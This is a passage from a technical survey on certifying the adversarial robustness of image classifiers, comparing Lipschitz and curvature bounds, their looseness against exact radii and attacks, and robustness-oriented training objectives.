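At x = (3, 2, 0) with R = 1, the triangle network's first unit stays on, its third stays off and its second is undecided. If s is the second unit's slope, the gradient is (1 − s, s, −1). The first two entries each range from 0 to 1 and the third is −1, so the bound is √3, or about 1.73. This is too large because bounding each entry separately ignores that the first two sum to 1 and so cannot both be 1.

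Splitting the problem into cases restores this connection. With s = 0 the gradient is (1, 0, −1), and with s = 1 it is (0, 1, −1). Both have length √2, so the bound becomes exact after one split. Shi and colleagues (2022) combined bound propagation with this kind of search, called branch and bound. Each further undecided unit can double the number of cases, so a complete search again takes exponential time. The search can also stop early and use the largest bound among the remaining cases.

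In deep networks, the ranges widen from layer to layer because the calculation at each layer assumes that all inputs can take their worst values at once. A larger ball widens them further and leaves more units undecided. Kuang and colleagues therefore consider bound propagation uninformative for large regions.

### Semidefinite programming

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps track of connections between units without listing cases. Compare any two inputs to the network. Let Δu be the resulting difference in one ReLU's input and Δz the difference in its output. The ReLU's average slope between the two points lies between 0 and 1, so Δz has the same sign as Δu, or is zero, and is no larger in size. A single quadratic inequality expresses this:

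Δz (Δu − Δz) ≥ 0.

The product bound uses only the fact that Δz is no larger than Δu in size. Kuang and colleagues use functions of the form σ(μx) − σ(λx) to show how bounds on the slope can improve on this. For ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x), size alone gives a Lipschitz constant of 5. Requiring the slopes to be between 0 and 1 reduces it to 3, because changes in the two terms can no longer reinforce each other. The true constant is 1, since both ReLUs switch on at x = 0, but the slope bounds don't include this fact.

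LipSDP looks for the smallest L for which there are non-negative weights λ_i, one per unit, such that

L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² ≥ Σ_i λ_i Δz_i (Δu_i − Δz_i)

for all possible values of Δx and the Δz_i. Here Δx is the difference between the two inputs to the network, and Δf is the difference between its outputs. In a real network the right-hand side is never negative. The left-hand side therefore cannot be negative either, which means that L is a valid Lipschitz constant. All the terms are quadratic, so the condition amounts to requiring that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Minimising L² under such a condition is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard software can solve.

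For the triangle network, a weight of 3 for each unit gives L = 1.5, and no other weights give a smaller L. For the two diagonal matrices with a ReLU in between, LipSDP gives the exact constant of 10. In both examples, LipSDP matches the better of the two improvements that need little computation.

Some of the looseness remains because the inequality must hold even for combinations of Δx and Δz_i that no pair of inputs produces. In its global form, LipSDP also ignores the biases. For example, the function ReLU(x − a) − ReLU(x − a − 1) is a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 between x = a and x = a + 1. A sum of 100 such ramps has a maximum slope of 100 if they all start at 0, but only 1 if they start at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The two networks differ only in their biases, so LipSDP gives both the same bound, which must be at least 100. Kuang and colleagues prove that such examples exist for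 both ReLU and tanh networks, with an excess that grows in proportion to the number of hidden units.

The main practical difficulty is the size of the matrix, which covers all layers at once. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests on a laptop, LipSDP took 4 seconds for a network with 5 layers of 60 units and 417 seconds for one with 25 layers. They describe the growth as exponential, though these times rise roughly with the cube of the depth. A faster version uses one weight per layer instead of one per unit, but its bound is looser.

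### Solving one layer at a time

ECLipsE, a 2024 method by Xu and Sivaranjani, replaces the large matrix condition with a sequence of small ones, so running time grows linearly with depth. It chooses each layer's weights λ_i using the results from earlier layers and the next layer's weight matrix. These choices may not be optimal for the whole network, so the bound can be looser than LipSDP's.

Their newer method, ECLipsE-Gen-Local, uses the ball to narrow the range of possible slopes, as bound propagation does. At each layer, the calculation so far gives a Lipschitz constant for every unit's input. Multiplying this constant by the ball's radius bounds how far the input can move from its value at the centre. If a ReLU cannot switch within the ball, its slope is exactly 0 or 1, and the layer's semidefinite condition can use that value instead of the full range. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that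 narrower slope ranges never make the optimal bound of the full semidefinite program worse.

The method has three versions. "Acc" chooses one weight per unit, "Fast" chooses one per layer, and "CF" replaces the optimisation with a closed formula. The table shows results for a random ReLU network with 25 layers of 60 units, five inputs and two outputs. The local bounds apply to a ball of radius 1.

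| Method | Region | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | all inputs | 106,596 | not reported |
| LipSDP, one weight per unit | all inputs | 7.9 | 417 s |
| LipSDP, one weight per layer | all inputs | 30.6 | 186 s |
| ECLipsE | all inputs | 34.2 | 44 s |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, Acc | ball | 0.002 | 36 s |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, Fast | ball | 26.9 | 34 s |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, CF | ball | 206 | 0.3 s |

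The Acc version's bound of 0.002 is thousands of times smaller than any of the others, but this network is a favourable case. With 20 layers instead of 25, Acc gave 3.8 and LipSDP gave 1.6. In 11 of the 20 small networks that Xu and Sivaranjani tested, LipSDP's global bound was smaller than Acc's local one. In these cases, choosing the weights layer by layer loosened the bound more than the local information tightened it. A global bound is valid in every ball, so anyone with enough compute to run both methods can use the smaller result.

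LipSDP becomes too slow for much larger networks unless one divides the network into parts and multiplies their bounds. For a network with 70 layers of 120 units, the product bound was 8 × 10¹⁴. LipSDP, applied to blocks of 10 layers, gave 32,328 in 27 minutes, and Acc gave 4,764 in 24 minutes. CF took only 3.4 seconds but gave a much looser bound of 28 million. Even Acc's bound would certify only a tiny radius unless the gap were very large.

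Using a smaller ball can change the bound greatly. Xu and Sivaranjani used a 30-layer network with 128 units per layer and leaky ReLUs, which have a small positive slope instead of zero for negative inputs. The product bound was 3 × 10¹⁰. The gradient norm at the centre of the ball, which is a lower limit on the local constant, was 0.0015. Acc gave the following bounds.

| Radius of the ball | Acc bound |
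|---|---|
| 5 | 1,804,000 |
| 1 | 938,200 |
| 1/5 | 84,710 |
| 1/25 | 0.0090 |
| 1/125 | 0.0021 |
| 1/3125 | 0.0015 |

Between radii of 1/5 and 1/25, the bound falls by a factor of more than nine million. When no unit in a layer can switch, the layer is linear throughout the ball, and the method computes the exact product of its matrix and the next one instead of bounding their combined effect. If this happens in many layers, most of the compounding excess disappears. At the smallest radius, the bound equals the gradient norm at the centre to the precision reported, so it is essentially exact. However, because of the cap in the certificate theorem, a constant for a ball of radius 1/25 cannot certify a radius larger than 1/25.

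These networks had random weights. Xu and Sivaranjani also tested a trained MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 128 units, using the Fast version on 20 inputs and balls of several sizes. The average certified radius was 6.14 times larger than with the product bound of 236. The gain is useful but far smaller than the factors for the random networks, which were much deeper.

### Bounding the curvature instead

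An upper bound on the curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes, also gives a certificate. The second-order CLEVER score only estimates the curvature by sampling. Entesari and colleagues prove an upper bound M and use it in the same formula, so the resulting radius is certified. Their method works for tanh, sigmoid and similar units but not for ReLUs. If M holds for all inputs, the radius needs no cap.

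They calculate M layer by layer. Suppose g is the part of the network calculated so far and f is the next layer. The gradient of the combined function can change because g's gradient changes, or because the output of g moves to a place where f has a different gradient. In the 2-norm, this gives

M_new ≤ L_f M_g + M_f L_g²,

where the L's are Lipschitz constants of the functions and the M's are Lipschitz constants of their derivatives. If every layer has L = 2 and M = 1, the curvature bounds after one to four layers are 1, 6, 28 and 120, while the product bounds are 2, 4, 8 and 16. The curvature bound grows faster because the Lipschitz constant enters it squared. If every layer has L = 1, the layers' curvature constants simply add up, so the bound after four layers is only 4.

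Entesari and colleagues also prove when the curvature certificate is at least as large as the Lipschitz certificate. For two classes, their condition simplifies to

M ≤ 2L(L − G) / g(x),

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the gap and G is the dual norm of its gradient at the input. In the earlier example with a gap of 1, G = 1 and M = 4, the curvature certificate was 0.5. If L = 4, the Lipschitz certificate is only 0.25, and the curvature certificate would be at least as large for any M up to 24. The curvature certificate therefore helps most when the function is much flatter at the input than its Lipschitz constant suggests and cannot become steep quickly.

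Their calculation can also use the fact that a certificate compares only one fixed input, x, with other points. They define an "anchored" Lipschitz constant as the largest ratio of output change to input change when one of the two points is x. For tanh at x = 2, this constant is below 0.582, while the ordinary constant is 1. In the one-coordinate example, the anchored constant at x1 = 0 on a ball of radius 0.6 equals the average steepness on the way to the boundary, so it gives the exact radius. Anchoring thus removes the loss from using the maximum steepness, if one can compute a tight bound on the anchored constant.

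To test the curvature certificates on CIFAR-10, Entesari and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on the curvature bound. A six-layer fully connected network reached a certified robust accuracy of 52.1% at a 2-norm radius of 36/255, compared with 42.7% for the same architecture trained and certified with a Lipschitz method called CRM. Ordinary accuracy was also slightly higher (62.1% against 60.6%). Both the training and the certificate changed, so this comparison does not isolate the certificate's contribution.

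The curvature bound can also prove that an adversarial example exists within a certain distance, because it limits how much the gap's decrease can slow along the way. For a six-layer network with an ordinary accuracy of 56.19%, Entesari and colleagues certified 47.16% of test images as correct and robust at a radius of 36/255. They also proved that another 6.45% were correctly classified but had an adversarial example within that radius, so the true robust accuracy was at most 49.74%. The PGD attack lowered this upper limit to 48.46%, the share of images still correctly classified under it, so the true robust accuracy lies between 47.16% and 48.46%.

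## Measuring how loose the certificates are

A certificate can be small because the network is fragile or because the bound is loose. Brau and colleagues plot the gap of an ordinary ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 image. The gap is 10.2 at the image and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. No valid certificate for this image can exceed that distance, because the decision changes there. To measure looseness, one has to compare the certificate with the robustness radius, or with an attack distance if the radius is unknown.

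### Where a Lipschitz certificate loses

Tsuzuku and colleagues split the looseness into factors by comparing four numbers for each image:

g(x)/L_bound ≤ g(x)/L_global ≤ g(x)/L_local ≤ robustness radius.

Here L_bound is the computed upper bound, L_global is the gap's exact global Lipschitz constant, and L_local is its exact constant on a ball around the image. The last inequality holds if the ball reaches the decision boundary.

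At x1 = 0 in the one-coordinate example, the gap is 1, the global Lipschitz constant is 10, the local constant for a ball of radius 1 is 4, and the robustness radius is 0.6. Suppose a program computes an upper bound of 50 on the global constant. Dividing the gap by this bound gives a certificate of 0.02, which is 30 times too small. Dividing by the exact global constant would give 0.1, and dividing by the local constant would give 0.25. The factor of 30 is therefore the product of 5 from the loose upper bound, 2.5 from using the global constant instead of the local one, and 2.4 from the remaining difference between 0.25 and the radius.

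The factor of 5 comes from relaxation, in which the program saves time by allowing combinations of active units that no input produces. The factor of 2.5 comes from the slope of 10, which begins far beyond the boundary. The factor of 2.4 remains even with an exact local constant, because only the last third of the shortest path to the boundary is steep. With many coordinates, the gap may be steepest in directions that the shortest path does not take.

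Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated these factors for a small MNIST network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They trained one copy normally and another with a loss that includes the computed bound.

| Source of the loss | Ordinary training | Trained against the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Computed bound instead of the global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Global constant instead of a local one | 1.13 | 1.02 |
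| Local constant instead of the radius | 1.82 | 1.15 |

For the ordinary network, relaxation accounts for most of the loss. The median certificate was 0.012 and the median attack distance was 0.97, about 80 times as large. If the estimates are right, exact local constants would have raised the typical certificate to about 0.5, the most that a better calculation of the constant could achieve. For the network trained against the bound, the median ratio of attack distance to certificate was only 1.72. Its median certificate, 1.02, was larger than the ordinary network's median attack distance.

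For a third copy, trained on adversarial examples from the CW attack, the factor that remained with a local constant was above 2.4, the largest of the three networks. This is probably partly because adversarial training rewards a network for keeping its decision under attack but does not directly penalise steep slopes in harmless directions.

### How far to trust the split

The constants in this experiment are estimates. For each image, Tsuzuku and colleagues computed the gradient at 100 copies, each with random noise of length about 1 added, and took the largest gradient norm as the local constant. They used the largest of these local constants as the global constant. Sampling can miss steep regions, so both constants may be too low. They estimated the radius with DeepFool's attack distance, which may be too high.

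If the global constant is too low, the relaxation factor of 39.9 is too high. For example, the samples would miss a steep region far from every image, and the relaxation factor would then include that region's effect. The factor of 1.13 is a ratio of two underestimates, so it may be too high or too low. The factor of 1.82 may also be wrong in either direction, because underestimating the local constant lowers it and overestimating the radius raises it.

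The overall ratio is more reliable because the sampled constants cancel out of it. Only the radius is uncertain, and DeepFool can only overestimate it. The median looseness is therefore at most 1.72 for the network trained against the bound and at most about 80 for the ordinary network. Even if DeepFool's distances were 50% too large, the ordinary network's certificates would still be about 54 times too small.

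### Comparisons with exact radii

For very small networks, exact solvers can replace these estimates. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), Weng, Zhang and colleagues compared certificates, CLEVER scores and attack distances with exact radii from Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues. They used MNIST networks with two or three layers of weights and 20 units per hidden layer. Fast-Lip is their Lipschitz certificate. The certificates Fast-Lin and LP-Full bound the network's outputs directly, without a Lipschitz constant. The table gives average infinity-norm distances over 100 images.

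| Layers, target class | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | LP-Full | CLEVER | Exact radius | CW attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, runner-up | 0.0167 | 0.0191 | 0.0197 | 0.0235 | 0.0415 | 0.0438 |
| 2, random | 0.0270 | 0.0309 | 0.0319 | 0.0428 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| 2, least likely | 0.0398 | 0.0448 | 0.0462 | 0.0662 | 0.1171 | 0.1224 |
| 3, runner-up | 0.0094 | 0.0158 | 0.0171 | 0.0223 | 0.0423 | 0.0479 |
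| 3, random | 0.0142 | 0.0229 | 0.0246 | 0.0385 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |
| 3, least likely | 0.0196 | 0.0304 | 0.0326 | 0.0566 | 0.1045 | 0.1121 |

The numbers increase from left to right in every row. The exact radius is 2.5 to 2.9 times the Lipschitz certificate with two layers, and 4.5 to 5.3 times with three.

The average CLEVER score is below the average exact radius in all six rows. This is stronger evidence for the score than a comparison with attacks, but it does not show that the score never exceeds the exact radius for an individual image. The exact radius is 1.8 to 1.9 times the score in every row, regardless of depth. If CLEVER's sampled constants are roughly right, as they may well be for networks this small, a bound computed from the exact local constant would still be too small by about the same factor. The extra looseness of Fast-Lip in the three-layer network would then come almost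 entirely from relaxation.

Reluplex took between 38 seconds and 6 minutes per image for the two-layer network, and between 4.7 and 12.6 hours for the three-layer one. Fast-Lip took less than 10 milliseconds. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) presents an exact method that is 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex but still takes exponential time in the worst case.

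*Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) introduced another exact method, GeoCert. A ReLU network divides the input space into flat-sided regions and is linear on each one. GeoCert starts in the region that contains the input and repeatedly crosses the nearest side it has not yet crossed. When the nearest remaining side lies on the decision boundary, the distance to it is the robustness radius. Until then, the distance to the nearest remaining side is a valid certificate, and it never shrinks as the search continues.

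A Lipschitz bound can speed up the search. If a path from the input x to the boundary passes through y, its length is at least

‖x − y‖ + g(y)/L,

because the gap at y still has to close. Ordering the sides by this sum, GeoCert starts from the Lipschitz certificate and improves it. For five images on a network too large to finish in the five minutes allowed, it raised the Fast-Lip certificate by 3% to 28%.

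Jordan and colleagues also measured how loose Fast-Lip was on two small networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7. The average exact radius was about 1.2 times the certificate in the 2-norm and 1.4 times in the infinity-norm. One of these networks had two hidden layers of 20 units, as did the three-layer network for which Weng and colleagues found a factor of 4.5 or more. Fast-Lip can therefore be much looser on one network than on another with the same hidden layers. Unlike Weng and colleagues, Jordan and colleagues used only two classes and penalised the absolute size of the weights.

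Exact radii also show how much attacks overestimate the robustness radius. In the comparison by Weng and colleagues, the average CW distance was 4% to 19% above the average exact radius. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) finds that CW perturbations are often within 6.6% to 13% of the smallest possible. But on images that Jordan and colleagues show, the exact radius was on average 31.6% below the CW distance, so the CW distance was about 46% above the exact radius. An error of that size in DeepFool's distances would explain much of the measured ratio of 1.72.

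### Why bounding the outputs directly can do better

A certificate only has to prove that the gap stays positive throughout a ball. Computing the gap's exact minimum on every ball would give the exact radius, which is the radius of the largest ball with a positive minimum. Even an exact Lipschitz constant does not give the exact radius, because it also accounts for steep slopes that cannot change the decision.

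Take a network with one input and the gap

g(x) = 1 − x + 3 ReLU(−x).

The gap is 1 at x = 0. It falls at a rate of 1 to the right, reaching zero at x = 1, and rises at a rate of 4 to the left. The robustness radius is 1, but the exact Lipschitz constant is 4 on every ball around the input, so the Lipschitz certificate is 0.25.

Fast-Lin encloses each undecided ReLU between two parallel lines. On a ball of any radius around this input, the lower line for ReLU(−x) is −x/2. The gap is therefore at least 1 − 2.5x, which certifies a radius of 0.4. LP-Full solves a linear program, which can also use the fact that a ReLU's output is never negative. The gap is then at least 1 − x, which certifies the full radius of 1.

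Direct bounds also lose less precision when a ReLU's input range barely crosses zero. Suppose the input ranges from −0.01 to 1. Fast-Lin's two lines are then less than 0.01 apart, so they fix the output almost exactly for any given input. The slope could still be 0 or 1, and Fast-Lip has to allow for both. According to Weng and colleagues, many units in the last layers of a deep network could be either on or off, which makes Fast-Lip's bounds too loose. They compared the methods on larger networks with random target classes. The table divides the average CW distance in the 2-norm by the average certificate, so smaller numbers mean tighter certificates.

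| Network | Product bound | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 4.7 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| MNIST, 3 layers | 20 | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 11 | 29 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 285 | 67 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 71 | 231 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | about 3,400 | 239 | 16 |

Fast-Lin gives the tightest bounds throughout, and its advantage over Fast-Lip grows from almost nothing to a factor of about 15. Fast-Lip is looser than the product bound for the four-layer and six-layer networks, although it uses local information.

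Fast-Lip sometimes certifies a larger radius than the direct bounds do. In the 1-norm, on the two-layer network with 20 hidden units and random targets, it certified an average radius of 4.86, against 4.68 for LP-Full and 3.93 for Fast-Lin. The choice of norm helps because Fast-Lip usually loses accuracy when it combines its separate bounds on the gradient's entries into a norm. For 1-norm perturbations, the dual norm is the largest entry in absolute value, so this step loses nothing.

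The relaxation in direct bounds also loosens the certificate. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) tests linear programs that take much more computation on ten MNIST images. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the certified radii were still 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distances found by PGD. The factor was below 1.5 for networks trained with the relaxation itself, just as Lipschitz bounds are tightest on networks trained for them.

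Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the 1-norm radius of a ReLU network with n units to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, which is about 9 for 10,000 units. Their proof uses set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets that together contain every element of a collection. In the simplest version, the network has one input per set, each either 0 or 1, and the decision changes only when the chosen sets cover every element. The radius is then the number of sets in the smallest cover, which is hard to approximate. This result is for the worst case, and the radius of a trained network may be easier to bound.

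### Certificates and strong attacks on a recent network

Exact solvers cannot handle the larger networks now in use, so researchers compare certified robust accuracy with accuracy under attack. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) does this for the network BRONet-M, using AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. Most of BRONet-M's layers are 1-Lipschitz by design, meaning their Lipschitz constants are at most 1. The first layer has no such constraint, and training only discourages a large constant there. Each cell gives certified accuracy, then accuracy under attack, in percent, for a perturbation size measured in the 2-norm.

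| Perturbation size | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 81.1 | 54.3 | 41.0 |
| 36/255 | 69.9 / 76.1 | 40.0 / 47.3 | 29.2 / 36.3 |
| 72/255 | 55.3 / 69.7 | 28.7 / 41.0 | 19.7 / 31.7 |
| 108/255 | 40.4 / 62.6 | 19.4 / 35.5 | 12.3 / 27.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the difference grows from 6.2 percentage points at the smallest perturbation size to 22.2 at the largest. It can grow even if the certificates do not become looser. If every certificate were half the true radius, images with a true radius between ε and 2ε would be robust at size ε but not certified, and that range widens as ε grows.

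The table also gives a rough estimate of the factor. About 70% of the CIFAR-10 images have a certificate of at least 36/255, and about 70% withstand attacks of twice that size, so attack distances at this point in the distribution are about twice the certificates. The same comparison gives a factor slightly above 2 for CIFAR-100 and about 2.6 for Tiny-ImageNet. Some of this gap may exist because the attack doesn't find the smallest perturbation.

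The rest of the looseness remains even though most of the network's layers are 1-Lipschitz by design. Brau and colleagues explain that wherever the gradient's norm is below the bound, the score grows more slowly than the distance to the boundary, so the certificate underestimates that distance. Massena and colleagues add that a Lipschitz bound allows every output change up to a certain size, including changes that no nearby input produces.

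A network with a tighter certificate is not necessarily more robust. For the six-layer CIFAR-10 network that Entesari and colleagues certified with curvature bounds, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack were 1.3 points apart at a perturbation size of 36/255. BRONet-M's gap at the same size is almost five times as wide, but its certified accuracy is 69.9%, while the other network's accuracy under attack is below 50%. BRONet-M is therefore certainly the more robust of the two on the images tested.

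## Training objectives: penalising gradients or penalising a bound

A certificate cannot exceed a network's robustness radius, so certifying a larger radius requires training the network differently. Ordinary training minimises a loss that falls as the gap between the scores of the true class and its rivals grows, regardless of how steeply that gap changes around the image. One remedy is to penalise the gradients at the training images, an approach similar to the first-order estimate. Another is to penalise the number the certificate divides by, which is a computed upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

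### Gradient differences at the training images

Hein and Andriushchenko proposed a penalty they call the cross-Lipschitz functional. For n training images x_i and K classes, it is

Ω(f) = (1/(nK²)) Σ_i Σ_l Σ_m ‖∇f_l(x_i) − ∇f_m(x_i)‖₂²,

the mean squared length of the gradient differences over all pairs of classes. Training minimises the average cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, plus λΩ(f), where the constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

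The penalty uses differences because the loss does. For an image of class y, the cross-entropy is

log(1 + Σ_{k≠y} e^(f_k − f_y)),

so adding the same function to every score changes neither the loss nor the penalty nor any decision. Take the linear scores 10x1 + x2 and 10x1 − x2 from the earlier example. Their squared gradient lengths add up to 202, and a penalty on the separate gradients would mostly work against the shared term 10x1, which has no influence on the decision. The two gradients differ by only (0, 2), so Ω is 2.

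A low penalty does not by itself certify a radius, because the certificate theorem depends on the steepest gradient anywhere in a ball and the penalty measures only the gradient at the centre. In the one-coordinate example, suppose training makes the gap flat up to x1 = 0.4. The penalty at the input drops to zero, but the gap still falls at slope 4 beyond that point, so the decision changes at 0.65 instead of 0.6. If training also steepened the slope beyond 0.4 to 100, the radius would shrink to 0.41 while the penalty stayed at zero.

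A network may become flatter around the images as well as at them. Hein and Andriushchenko could check this for networks with one hidden layer, because their local formula gives certificates that do not depend on the penalty. They compared the penalty with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

On MNIST, the cross-Lipschitz networks tended to have larger certificates and larger attack distances, with similar or lower test error. The larger certificates are the stronger evidence of robustness, since a weak attack cannot produce them. For one handwritten 1, the attack needed a perturbation of length 2.6 to change the cross-Lipschitz network's decision, compared with 1.2 for weight decay and 1.1 for dropout. The image altered by 2.6 looked like something between a 1 and an 8, whereas the other two were still clearly a 1.

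The results on other data were less clear. On CIFAR-10 with randomly cropped, rotated and recoloured training images, the penalty gave good test error and attack distances, but the certificates did not improve significantly. Hein and Andriushchenko suspect that a network with one hidden layer is too weak for this dataset. On German traffic signs, the penalty raised attack distances above those of weight decay, but dropout reached similar distances with much better accuracy.

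They also trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Attack distances were two to three times as large as with weight decay or dropout, but accuracy was slightly worse. Training took ten times as long, because each update had to differentiate the network's gradients as well as its scores. Their certificate formula does not cover deep networks, so the attack is the only evidence for this result. The attack follows linear approximations of the network, which depend on the same kind of gradients that the penalty shrinks, so some of the increase could come from gradient masking.

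### The gradient of the loss

The loss is a single number, so its gradient needs only one backward pass, however many classes there are. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, therefore penalise the loss gradient instead of the score gradients. Their objective has the form

average loss + ε · (average of ‖∇ℓ‖) + λ · (largest ‖∇ℓ‖),

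where ℓ is the loss of one image as a function of its pixels, and the norm is the dual norm.

The middle term penalises the average gradient norm, which is nearly the same as adversarial training. Moving an image by a distance ε in the direction that raises the loss fastest increases the loss by about ε‖∇ℓ‖. Finlay and colleagues therefore implement the term by training on images perturbed in this way. They also add the last term, which penalises the Lipschitz constant of the loss. This constant is the largest gradient norm over all inputs, and they replace it with the largest norm in the current batch of 128 images.

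This is an underestimate, as Finlay and colleagues acknowledge. They prefer it to the product bound, which was between 10¹² and 10²³ for their networks. For an undefended 34-layer ResNeXt, the largest gradient norm they measured on test images was 13.7. The product bound is too large to be useful here, but the true constant could lie anywhere between it and 13.7.

The table gives their results for the ResNeXt on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack in the 2-norm. Some versions also have an extra layer that applies tanh to the scores before the softmax.

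| Training | Error without attack | Error at size 0.1 | Median attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.07% | 53.98% | 0.09 |
| Largest-gradient penalty | 4.28% | 19.13% | 0.21 |
| Adversarial | 3.58% | 13.54% | 0.30 |
| Adversarial, with penalty | 4.13% | 12.52% | 0.31 |
| Ordinary, tanh layer | 4.05% | 23.97% | 0.34 |
| Adversarial, tanh layer | 3.80% | 12.71% | 0.61 |
| Adversarial, tanh layer, with penalty | 4.08% | 12.12% | 0.56 |

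On its own, the penalty more than doubles the attack distance. Added to adversarial training, it makes hardly any difference, and in networks with the tanh layer it lowers the median distance from 0.61 to 0.56. The tanh layer gives the largest single gain, but that gain is suspect because a saturating function can mask gradients without making the decisions more stable. Finlay and colleagues tried the Boundary attack, which uses no gradients, and found it weaker than PGD on all their networks. But they ran it on only 1,000 images for 5,000 steps each, so masking remains possible.

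A more basic problem with penalising the loss gradient is that training can reduce the penalty on correctly classified images just by making the network more confident. With two classes, the loss gradient equals the gradient of the gap multiplied by the probability the network gives the wrong class. In the one-coordinate example, the gap is 1 and its slope is 0.5, so the wrong class has probability 0.27 and the loss gradient is 0.13. Multiplying both scores by 10 raises the slope to 5 but lowers that probability to 0.000045, so the loss gradient falls to about 0.0002 while the robustness radius stays at 0.6. Using the largest gradient in the batch partly counters this problem, because the largest loss gradients tend to belong to images the network is unsure about or gets wrong.

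Finlay and colleagues describe their guarantees as verifiable. If the loss has Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation of size ε can raise it by at most Lε. An image x is certain to be classified correctly while its loss ℓ(x) is below ln 2, about 0.69, because the true class then has a probability above one half. The certified radius is therefore (0.69 − ℓ(x))/L. For the network with all the defences, the largest loss gradient on the test images was 9.22. Even if this were the true Lipschitz constant, no certificate from this formula could exceed 0.075, whereas the median attack distance was 0.56. The 0.075 is also an estimate, because 9.22 is only the largest value at the images themselves.

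### Lipschitz-margin training

Tsuzuku and colleagues put the computed bound itself into the loss. The user chooses a radius c, measured in the 2-norm, that the network should certify. Lipschitz-margin training then follows these steps for each batch.

1. Compute the scores of every image.
2. Compute the product bound L from the current weights.
3. Add √2cL to the score of every wrong class.
4. Apply the softmax and the usual cross-entropy to the altered scores.
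5. Update the weights, taking into account their effect on L as well as on the scores.

The third step adds √2cL, which is the most that a perturbation of size c can reduce the gap. If the true class still has the highest score, the gap is larger than √2cL, so the certificate is larger than c. Computing the ordinary loss on the altered scores therefore measures how well the network certifies at radius c instead of how well it classifies.

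Suppose a network with L = 2 gives an image the scores 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. The gap between the top two scores is 2, so the certificate is 2/(√2 × 2) = 0.71. The table shows how the loss changes with c.

| Target radius c | Amount added | Altered scores | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0 | 5, 3, 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 5, 4.41, 2.41 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 5, 5.83, 3.83 | 1.28 |

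With c = 1, the second class scores higher than the first, and the image counts as an error although the network classifies it correctly. Training can reduce the loss by widening the gap or by lowering L. If L fell from 2 to 1 with the same scores, the loss would drop from 1.28 to 0.49.

Doubling all the scores makes the network more confident but also doubles L, so the certificate stays at 0.71, and the loss at c = 1 rises from 1.28 to 1.85. This is the advantage over limiting only the Lipschitz constant, since Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that rescaling the output is enough to do that.

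#### Why a large target favours a constant function

An image with certificate r has a gap of √2L(r − c) after the addition. For a given r, a larger L can widen this gap when r is above c, but it makes the gap more negative and the loss worse when r is below c. So if c is larger than any certificate the network can reach, training minimises the loss by reducing L to zero, which leaves a constant function that gives every class the same score for every image.

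With three classes, a constant function has a loss of ln 3, or 1.10, which is lower than the loss of 1.28 at c = 1 for the image in the table. The distance between images of different classes also limits the radii that any network can reach. Tsuzuku and colleagues describe their method as interpolating between an expressive but very uneven function and a constant one, with c setting the position between them.

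Too strong a penalty early on made training unstable. The training procedure therefore starts with a small c and raises it steadily over the first five passes through the data. It also caps the addition at the amount that brings the runner-up level with the true class, and omits it for images that the network misclassifies.

#### How exact the bound is during training

Step 2 requires the spectral norm of every layer, which would be slow to compute accurately at each update. Tsuzuku and colleagues instead run one step of power iteration per update, starting from the vector from the previous update. The weights change little between updates, so the vector stays close to the one that full power iteration would give. The extra computation is about that of adding one image to the batch. The L in the training loss is therefore an estimate of an upper bound, and it may be too low.

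The final certificates can use either of two safer calculations, an exact singular value decomposition or the result of the power iteration plus an error margin. With one random starting vector, the margin is guaranteed to be large enough with a probability of only about 20%. With 128 starting vectors, the largest result is too small with a probability below 10⁻¹². Imprecise norms during training can therefore make it less effective, but they do not make these certificates false.

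#### Results on MNIST and SVHN

On the small MNIST network, the median certificate rose from 0.012 with ordinary training to 1.02. A certificate above 1 rules out every attack that changes a single pixel, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. In the infinity-norm, however, 1.02 guarantees only 1.02/28 = 0.036. Kolter and Wong trained the same architecture with a much slower method designed for that norm and reported protection against perturbations of size 0.1 for more than 94% of images.

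Tsuzuku and colleagues also trained a 16-layer wide residual network on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, with c = 0.01. They compared their method with weight decay and with two methods that control each layer separately. Parseval networks push the weight matrices towards orthogonality, and spectral norm regularization penalises each layer's spectral norm. The table gives percentage accuracy under the CW attack.

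| Attack size | Lipschitz-margin training | Weight decay | Spectral norm regularization | Parseval network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.38 | 98.31 | 98.27 | 98.30 |
| 0.2 | 86.90 | 72.38 | 73.66 | 71.35 |
| 0.5 | 55.11 | 20.98 | 20.35 | 17.92 |
| 1.0 | 17.69 | 2.02 | 1.39 | 0.94 |

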